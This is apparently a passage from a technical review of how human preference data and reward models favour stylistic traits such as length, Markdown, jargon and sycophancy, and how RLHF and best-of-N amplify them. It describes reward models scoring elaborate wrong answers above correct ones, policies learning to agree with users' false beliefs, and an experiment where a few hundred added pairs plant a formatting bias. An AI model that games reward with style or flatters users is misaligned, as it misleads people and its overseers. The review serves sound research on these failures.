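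The features account for much, but not all, of what is predictable in the votes. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.67, and a reward model trained on the same votes averaged 0.77. The gap was small on Arena (0.70 against 0.72) but large on HH-RLHF (0.59 against 0.79), where the features miss most of what the reward model learned. This may be partly because the method uses answers without their prompts, since adding information about the prompt improved predictions on HH-RLHF.

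Another check is whether the features match annotators' own reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators had written down why they chose an answer, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The high rate of chance matches is unsurprising because some features are broad, such as giving concrete, practical suggestions.

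### Votes as written principles

In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from the judgments and tries to recover a list that would produce them. A language model reads pairs of answers with their votes and proposes principles that might explain the votes. An embedding model groups similar proposals, and the method keeps one from each group, tests those against the votes and drops the ones that do badly. The finished constitution is scored by its agreement, which is the percentage of the original votes that a language model reproduces when it judges the same pairs by those principles.

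A short list of principles is easier to read than a table of coefficients, and a developer can give it directly to an LLM judge. But a vague principle can predict human votes while explaining very little about them. A model told only to pick the clearer and more helpful answer would probably match many human votes, because it already has some idea of what people like.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten traits or principles per dataset from each. With length held constant, 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The principles tended to be broad, such as "the answer addresses the request with creativity and clarity", and they missed the preference for Markdown on Arena. Movva and colleagues invented one of the methods, though, and their comparison favors long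 lists of distinct traits, which their method produces. When they put both sets into one regression, 21 of the principles were still significant, so the principles captured some information that the features missed.

### When style travels with quality

All of these methods find associations, and an association can be a poor guide to what people want. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, more than almost any other trait. Yet 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs, they found that annotators were rejecting answers that strayed from the question. For example, one user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a black tuxedo, and the losing one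 recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet.

Length raises the same difficulty, except that the hidden factor is usually something that improves the answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that shows its steps is both longer and better. Suppose voters care only about content, and models A and B are equally good except that A also explains its reasoning on half the prompts. If A wins 73% of the time on those prompts and 50% on the rest, it wins 61.5% overall, a lead of about 80 Elo points.

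Suppose the analyst now adds length to the regression, with z equal to 1 when A explains itself and 0 when it doesn't. The best fit gives length a coefficient of 1, since σ(1) is 73%, and gives the two models the same strength. A's lead disappears from the ranking, and the regression shows a strong preference for length even though the voters had none.

Something like this may have happened with loading time, which Scale AI also included in its regression. Users favoured answers that took longer to arrive. Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though it acknowledges that another factor may be involved. Models that reason before they answer are slower, and on difficult prompts the "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. If the extra time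 improved its answers, the correction lowered its rank for a real difference in quality.

Omitting a variable from the regression can also inflate a trait's estimated effect. LMSYS found that formatting hardly mattered on Arena once length was controlled, while Movva and colleagues, who also controlled for length, found an effect of 19 points. The two results are on different scales, and LMSYS splits formatting into three coefficients. But LMSYS also estimates each model's strength, while the regression by Movva and colleagues doesn't account for which model wrote the answer. If the better models on Arena also use more Markdown, part of the 19 points comes from the quality of those models rather than their formatting.

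A single coefficient per trait also assumes that the trait has the same effect everywhere. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) added length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt to reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Each feature had a weak effect by itself, but combinations of them influenced the predictions. Arena's decision about its search leaderboard also suggests that a trait's effect depends on context. Readers may welcome an extra paragraph in an essay but dislike one in a list of search results, and a single coefficient would average the two effects and misstate both.

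The cause of a vote matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with the chosen answers. A reward model trained on Community Alignment could penalize answers that discuss sustainability even when a user asks about it. Movva and colleagues also showed that their features can identify votes that shape a reward model. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 Arena pairs where the feature for refusing unsafe requests was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9% with the original data. Guessing would score 25%.

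When ranking models, some traits are safer to control for than others, depending on why voters favour them. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so it added a coefficient for each. Being on the left cannot make an answer more accurate, so subtracting that advantage removes no credit for quality. But a longer answer may be better because the extra words add useful content. More votes of the same kind won't settle how much of its advantage is deserved, so researchers need counterfactual pairs. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and Markdown on voters. The test is much easier with a reward model, because a researcher can score both answers in a pair without asking anyone to vote.

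## How reward models exaggerate raters' stylistic preferences

A reward model trained to predict raters' choices can favour bullet points more strongly than the raters do. This happens because many scoring rules fit the same comparisons, and the rules based on style are easier to learn.

Suppose raters care only about accuracy and always choose the more accurate answer, which has more bullets in 80% of pairs. Predicting their choices from accuracy takes factual knowledge, such as whether salt draws wine out of cotton. A reward model that only detects hyphens at the start of lines can still predict 80% of the choices. If the model can't tell which answer is more accurate in half of the pairs, bullets are the best predictor it has for that half. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best fit on those pairs gives the answer with more bullets a reward 1.4 higher, even though the raters didn't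 care about bullets.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) attributes reward models' stylistic biases to both the data and the learning process. Surface cues in the data predict which answer won, and training finds a solution that relies on them. The paper cites earlier work in which the longer answer won in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Scores from reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length.

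Zhang and colleagues counted how often six other traits appeared in a mixture of 700,000 comparisons, labelled partly by people and partly by models. They also tested FsfairX, an open reward model trained on that mixture, on answers with and without each trait.

| Trait | Chosen answers with the trait | Rejected answers with the trait | FsfairX scores the version with the trait higher |
|---|---|---|---|
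| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, …") | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.50% | 0.61% | 15% |

FsfairX favors the same side of all six traits as its training data, but usually much more strongly. Emojis appear in about one in 200 chosen answers and one in 160 rejected ones, yet FsfairX, trained on that data, scores the version of an answer without emojis higher 85% of the time.

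Part of this jump would occur even if the reward model matched raters' preferences exactly. If bold text rarely appears in both answers of a pair, the table implies that an answer with bold text beat one without it about 58% of the time. A reward model that learned this rate would have a reward gap of 0.3 for bold text. If two answers were otherwise identical, it would score the bold one higher every time, even though it predicts that 42% of raters would choose the plain one. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest score however small the lead, so the 95.5% matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the reward gap is too large. Traits that a reward model scores highly but people dislike would be better evidence.

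### Rewriting an answer twice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed reward models and people the same counterfactual pairs, which tested five traits: length, structure (a list in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then rewrote it to add one of the traits. For length, the researchers told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the trait. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original.

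The second rewrite is needed because a language model rarely changes only the intended feature. When GPT-4o adds bullets, it may also correct a typo or swap in a few words it uses more often. Comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would count these accidental edits as an effect of the bullets. Comparing two rewrites should avoid most of this error because they should share most of the accidental edits.

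The method works less well for vagueness than for some other traits, because making an answer vaguer also changes its content. Under the instructions, the vague version had to cover a wide range of aspects without enough detail, while the specific version had to cover one of them in more depth.

The questions also differed by trait. For structure, jargon and length, the researchers took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing.

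Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for every trait, and the majority decided. From these judgments, Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated two figures. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the trait higher, and people have a skew too, based on their majority votes. Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority prefer different versions. (Elsewhere, the word usually means that a model's stated probabilities don't match how often it is right.)

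Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters had an average miscalibration of 39.4% across the five traits. Choosing at random would have conflicted with the majority half the time.

Length is the clearest case of exaggeration. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. The arithmetic described above can't explain this, because it makes a slight preference look stronger without reversing it. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers did prefer longer answers, but those answers had room for more information, whereas the extra words here were meant to add none.

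People chose the version with jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%, close to an even split. One rewrite, for example, turned a remark about healthy blood pressure into "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The models' scores also conflicted with the majority's choice in more than half of the pairs, so they did not predict which jargon people would accept.

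The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. People chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs. The study therefore found no exaggeration of people's preference for lists, although its instructions told participants to pay close attention to formatting, which may have made them favour it more than usual.

People and reward models also had similar skews for sycophancy, but they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, so they often preferred the sycophantic answer in different pairs. This disagreement may come as much from the human judgments as from the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The rates were 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, though people could also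 vote for a tie, which may have lowered them. No reward model could reliably match majorities that are partly random. People agreed with one another more on jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. These judgments have a different weakness, since the researchers could probably tell which version was supposed to be vague. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of these pairs, far more often than the researchers chose it.

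The study also measured each trait directly, for example by counting tokens, and correlated the difference between the two versions with which one was chosen. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the traits as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The opposite signs matter more than the ratio, because they mean that, on average, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of a trait, while the reward model tended to score it higher.

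### Who labelled the training data

All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, from the company Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The researchers attribute these choices to human annotators and conclude that the models magnified a mild human preference.

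But people supplied few of the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe where the collection's 81,973 pairs came from:

| What decided the label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 |
| People's helpfulness ratings | 7,221 |
| A rule that prefers refusals for harmful prompts and answers for harmless ones | 6,709 |

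Skywork lists the pairs in the last row as human-labelled, although under the rule no one's stylistic preferences could affect the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection, from which Skywork had removed about 5,000 of the ArmoRM pairs. Even in that version, about 70% of the labels came from ArmoRM and about 9% from people's helpfulness ratings.

The 65.5% therefore mostly describes the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, and may not reflect a preference for lists at all. When Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM, it scored the version with bold text higher 98% of the time, but the version with a list higher only 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Half of the pairs it labelled for Skywork are mathematics problems, where an answer set out in steps may simply be better.

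The study shows that widely used reward models often favor different styles than people do, but it doesn't show that the models exaggerate their own raters' preferences. The raters' labels don't fully account for the models' preferences either. In the training sample, length had about the same correlation with the labels as it had with the choices of the study's participants. Those participants tended to choose the shorter version, yet the models tended to score the longer one higher. Developers build reward models from language models that have already been through other training, and some of the preference for length may come from that training.

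### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the models. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given trait, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs per trait teaches a reward model to associate the trait with the worse answer. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

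Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The gains were uneven:

| Trait | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
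| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves. For structure, the models had matched people before the repair, and the new examples pushed them past that point. The method penalizes a trait whether or not anyone has established that the models overvalue it. (Other repairs, covered later, have their own side effects.)

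Fine-tuning on the counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The models then scored the longer version higher in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1%, and the version with jargon higher in just over 23%, down from 47.5%.

### How little data it takes

A few hundred pairs can create a bias as well as reduce one. Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, the dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which either answer contained a format they were studying, which left 71,600 pairs. They added a small number of pairs in which only the chosen answer had a list or bold text. They trained a reward model on each mixture and measured how often it scored the formatted version of an answer higher, counting ties as half.

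| Pairs added | Lists | Bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About a hundred pairs did most of the work for lists, and doubling the largest dose to 1.40% only raised the figure to 79.5%.

Learning to prefer lists was easier in this experiment than it would be with ordinary data. The researchers had removed all lists from the original pairs before adding new ones, so no training example contradicted the pattern that lists win. In a normal dataset, thousands of answers with lists lose. The researchers also built the test pairs in the same way as the added ones. The result therefore shows how readily a reward model learns to prefer a format when all the relevant examples favour it, but not how much bad data would bias a commercial model. The experiment also didn't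 involve human raters, because GPT-4 labelled the original pairs and the researchers chose the winners in the added ones.

The reward model trained without any added pairs still favoured bold text 57.5% of the time, although its preference data contained no bold text. With 200 test examples, that is only about two standard errors from an even split. If the preference is real, it is another sign that a reward model can inherit a preference from the language model it is built on.

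Zhang and colleagues next used their reward models to select answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to train it. In best-of-N sampling, they used a reward model biased toward both bold text and lists. As N, the number of drafts, grew to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose only modestly, from 42.8% to 51.9%, as did the share with lists, from 57.1% to 64.4%.

When the policy was instead trained with DPO on pairs picked by a reward model, bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models tested, including the one trained without added pairs. Using the biased reward models generally led the policy to produce more of the formats they favoured.

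The increase was larger when the researchers repeated the process. They started from a model that used less formatting, split the prompts into three batches, and had the latest version of the policy write the answers for each batch. After one round of training on a third of the prompts, the policy used about as much bold text and as many lists as one trained on all the prompts at once. After three rounds, it used far more. Each round starts from answers that already have more formatting, so the reward model can keep selecting for it. The next section derives a formula for how much a given reward gap should increase a trait, depending on the optimization pressure.

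### General rules and memorized exceptions

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines what reward models learn from human ratings. It uses PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues searched for stylistic traits. People supplied all the ratings in both.

They trained a small reward model 25 times on each dataset, leaving out a different fifth of the users each time. Every pair was training data in 20 runs and new to the model in the other five. For each pair, they compared the probability the model gave the rater's choice in the two cases. If the model predicts a pair well only after training on it, it has memorized that pair. They then measured 84 features of the answers, such as complexity, politeness and emotion, and tested which predicted the results.

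On pairs they had not been trained on, the reward models relied heavily on length and complexity. They predicted raters' choices better when the longer answer had won than when the shorter one had. Training on a pair reduced this difference, because the models could memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the pairs that depended most on memorization tended to have a very brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models generalized the rule that compliant answers win and had to memorize the cases in which a refusal won.

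This helps explain how exaggeration can go unnoticed. A reward model can fit its training data well by memorizing the many cases where a rater preferred the short answer, and still favour longer answers almost everywhere else. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers that these memorized exceptions don't cover.

The strongest predictor in PRISM, whose answers come from 21 models, was which chatbot wrote an answer. The reward model's input didn't include the chatbots' names, but it could pick up the differences from their styles. It predicted new pairs much less well when a usually popular chatbot had lost to an unpopular one. Favouring the popular chatbots is reasonable up to a point, since raters did prefer them, but a policy could learn to write like a popular chatbot without giving equally good answers. This cue was missing in Community Alignment, where one model wrote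 every answer. A stronger predictor there was the users' education group, which largely coincided with a second wave of recruitment.

Easy pairs also accounted for much of the reward models' memorization. When a rater had scored one answer far above the other, training on the pair made the model much more confident about it, but the size of the rater's preference was only weakly related to how well the model predicted the pair without having trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, even after the model ranks the answers correctly. They would prefer a model that memorized hard cases and handled obvious ones by general rules. For PRISM, part of the effect may come from the training formula, which used the size of each rater's preference. However, the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment,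 where the formula did not use it.

Unlike length, sycophancy contributed little to the predictions in either dataset. These results are all associations, and five training runs that leave out a pair give only a rough estimate of how well a model predicts that pair. The reward model had only one billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Even so, the study comes closer than *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to showing that reward models exaggerate raters' own preferences, because humans labeled the pairs and the models relied on length more for new pairs than for pairs they had trained on.

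### Setting style against correctness

A reward model that favours length does most harm when the longer answer is wrong. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence then raised its score to 4.66.

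RM-Bench tests for this systematically, with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each has a correct and an incorrect answer. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both, so that a reward model can't succeed by recognizing the style of a better chatbot. For general knowledge, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors, which people then confirmed. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one right and one wrong. For safety, the correct answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it only sounds harmful.

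GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is measured on the three comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy on the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy on the three in which the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A reward model unaffected by style would have the same accuracy on all three, while one that scored answers only by how elaborate their style was would get 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones.

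| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

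The model in the first row had the best average of the nearly 40 tested in 2024, yet it did worse than guessing on hard comparisons. Its accuracy on hard math comparisons was 28.4%, so it usually scored a more elaborately presented wrong solution above a right one. The rewards implied by DPO models could be just as biased. For example, Tulu-2-DPO-13B scored 86.9% on easy comparisons and 37.7% on hard ones.

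Hard accuracy can mislead when read alone. SOLAR did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests a bias toward short or plain answers. Wang and colleagues raised the hard accuracy of a reward model trained on Skywork's data from 42.4% to 56.6% by reweighting its training pairs, but its easy accuracy fell by almost as much. The short answers also contain less information than the detailed ones. In the general-knowledge part, they average 40 tokens, while the detailed ones average more than 350, so a model that prefers detail is partly favoring information. Choosing a false answer over a true one is still an error, but hard accuracy measures more than a preference for padding.

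Scores have improved a lot since 2024. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People labelled a small part of them using search engines and other tools, and language models used those labels as examples for judging more pairs. The best resulting model, which also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scores only about four points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones. These models were still among the best in June 2026, when *Skill-RM* (2026) reported an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own method, which uses a general-purpose language model as the judge.

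A strong bias toward length and Markdown is therefore avoidable. Careful data is only part of the explanation, because two Skywork models of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs but built from different language models, reached 86.5% and 70.1% on hard comparisons. RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a model with a high score may still favor confident wording, jargon or flattery.

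It is less clear how well these scores predict the results of training a policy on the reward model. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that reward models with higher hard accuracy in the general-knowledge part produced policies that relied less on style, but they compared only four models. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the policies' performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

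Reward models with nearly identical scores on standard benchmarks other than RM-Bench can also lead to very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three such benchmarks. The reward rose steadily during training with both, but one policy's performance collapsed.

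## How optimization against a reward multiplies a stylistic trait

If a reward model scores answers with a stylistic trait slightly higher, training can make that trait appear in most of a chatbot's answers. How common the trait becomes depends on the reward gap, the optimization pressure and how often the starting model already shows it. For an idealized version of training, a short formula connects these three factors.

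### The ideal policy

The policy maximizes average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model). Take a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the trained policy's, and r(y) for the reward. Suppose training could set every π(y) freely, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the result in a few lines. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the value of a little extra probability,

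r(y) − (1/β) × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1]

must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β·r(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β·r) over the starting model's answers and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Training weights each answer by exp(β·r), which grows exponentially with its reward r. If 62% of raters prefer bulleted advice about a wine stain to a plain version, the bulleted version's reward is 0.5 higher. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of the bulleted version over the plain one by e⁵, or about 148.

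β and the reward affect the policy only through their product. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can still produce different policies. The examples below use the Bradley-Terry scale.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the ideal policy to work out what happens to a trait. Let g(y) measure the trait, for example 1 for an answer with a list and 0 for one without, or the share of words in bold. The policy's average g equals the starting model's average of g × exp(β·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average leaves

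change in average g = Cov(g, exp(β·r)) / Z

A trait thus becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, meaning that the starting model's answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. Shapira and colleagues study agreement with users' false beliefs, but this theorem holds for any trait on a bounded scale. It also holds whatever the reason for the correlation, so lists spread if raters like lists or if lists merely tend to contain better advice.

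When β is small, exp(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r). For a yes-or-no trait that the starting model shows with probability p, that comes to

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

With weak pressure, then, it is enough to compare two averages. With stronger pressure, the yes-or-no case still has an exact answer in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

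odds after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

Here m₁ is the average weight of the answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average weight of those without it.

### From 52.4% of raters to 43% of answers

In the word-choice experiment described earlier, raters chose the version with more chatbot vocabulary 52.4% of the time. As a reward gap, that is δ = ln(0.524/0.476) ≈ 0.096. Suppose an answer's reward is δ if it has the trait, plus some amount for everything else, and that this other amount is independent of the trait. The other amount then cancels out of m₁/m₀, and training multiplies the odds by exp(βδ). If the starting model shows the trait in 10% of its answers, the result is:

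| β | Weight of the KL penalty (1/β) | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 122 | 93% |

Lamparth and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.02 in their training runs, so the last row is not an extreme setting, though their reward model's scores may be on a different scale.

The exponential also magnifies errors in the estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 52.4% ran from about 49% to 55%. At β = 20, a true preference of 49% would cut the trait from 10% of answers to 5%, and a true preference of 55% would raise it to 86%.

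*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) compares how often a policy gives each answer with how often raters prefer it. If raters split 51% to 49% between two answers and there is no KL penalty, the ideal policy always gives the majority's answer. If β is 1 and the starting model gives all answers the same probability, the policy reproduces the 51% to 49% split. If β is 20 and the starting probabilities are again equal, the policy gives an answer preferred by 52.4% of raters 87% of the time.

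Whether that is a distortion depends on which preferences produce the 52.4%. If every reader very slightly prefers the trait, a model that nearly always shows it serves them all. If 52.4% of readers like it and the rest strongly dislike it, the same model annoys almost half its audience. These cases look the same in a comparison dataset with one rating per pair.

According to the odds formula, subtracting (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer with the trait would keep the trait at its starting rate. In the example, this correction equals δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a trait that would otherwise spread, this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it.

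### Best-of-N depends on the competition

For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive a similar formula:

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Best-of-N looks only at rank, so the effect of a small reward gap depends on how much the drafts differ in other ways.

Suppose again that 10% of drafts have the trait and δ is 0.096. If the drafts otherwise receive equal rewards, best-of-16 returns one with the trait whenever there is one, which is 81% of the time. The result would be the same if δ were 0.001. But if the rest of the reward varies between drafts, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, only about 12% of the selected drafts have the trait. Even with 256 drafts to choose from, the share reaches just 13%, because a gap of 0.096 rarely changes which draft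 ranks first. This fits the modest rise in bold text and lists that Zhang and colleagues saw with 256 drafts. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, a limit that the exponential formula doesn't have.

### What the worked example leaves out

The example assumes that the starting model has a 10% chance of showing the trait on every prompt. The average would also be 10% if the model always wrote lists for a tenth of prompts and never for the others. Then p(1 − p) would be zero for every prompt, and training would change nothing.

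A starting model that never shows the trait will never acquire it this way, because multiplying zero odds by any number gives zero. In practice, a very rare trait is also unlikely to be amplified, because training samples a limited number of answers and can't reward a trait that appears in none of them. Supervised fine-tuning therefore determines which styles the reward can amplify later.

The effect compounds over repeated rounds of training. If a developer trains with β = 10, then trains the resulting model again with the same β and reward, the weights from the two rounds multiply to exp(20·r). The trait goes from 10% to 23% after the first round and 43% after the second. Zhang and colleagues' policy also used far more formatting after three rounds than after one, although their training did not match this calculation exactly.

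Treating the trait as independent of content quality is also a strong assumption. If answers with the trait tended to have better content, worth another 0.1 in reward, about 85% of answers would have the trait at β = 20, instead of 43%. Most of the rise to 85% would be a side effect of rewarding good content.

Optimization can also make a trait less common despite its higher average reward, if a few answers without the trait have very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case like the following. Every bulleted answer has a reward of 1. Plain answers have a reward of 0, except for one in a hundred, which is brilliant and has a reward of 3. Bulleted answers score far higher on average, and at β = 1 their share of answers rises from 10% to 20%. At β = 3 it falls below 3%, because exp(β·r) is so large for the few brilliant plain answers that they outweigh all the others. Similarly,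 a trait with a low average reward can spread because a few answers with it score extremely well.

Winning most comparisons also doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. Suppose 95% of bulleted answers beat plain ones 60% of the time, while the other 5% have broken formatting and win once in 10,000 comparisons. Bulleted answers then win 57% of comparisons overall. But the broken ones have such low rewards that they pull the bulleted average below the plain one, so weak optimization would make bullets rarer.

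Finally, real policies fall short of the ideal one because a neural network can't set each answer's probability separately, and developers stop training before it reaches the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the simple case in which valid outputs earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0. The ideal policy would keep the starting model's variety among valid outputs. But if the network can't represent that policy, training with a weak KL penalty should push it toward repeating a few valid outputs. A style that those outputs happen to share could then become dominant even though the reward doesn't favour it.

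### Testing the direction of change

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts which way a policy moves. Some of their prompts were factual questions with a mistaken guess added, such as a user asking whether unused muscle becomes fat and tentatively suggesting that it does. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers.

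The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rates were similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N with answers from a different model, which wasn't told to agree or disagree. As N grew, agreement with the user became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap. We would expect some match because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, but the test does show that a gap measured on staged answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than a fine-tuned version. They compared only one pair of models, though, and the comparison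 doesn't show that the reward gap was the cause.

Style may account for part of the gap. An answer written to support the user can sound warmer and more confident than one written to correct them, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. Their prompts also don't all cleanly test false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

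### How much of the reward was length

The best-known early evidence of amplification concerns length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three kinds of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one worse.

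"A Long Way to Go" traced the source of the gain in reward by sorting answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing rewards before and after training within each range. The part of the total gain that did not appear within these ranges came from writing longer answers.

| Data | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% of pairs | 100, 230 | 98% |
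| RLCD | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 73% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 47% |

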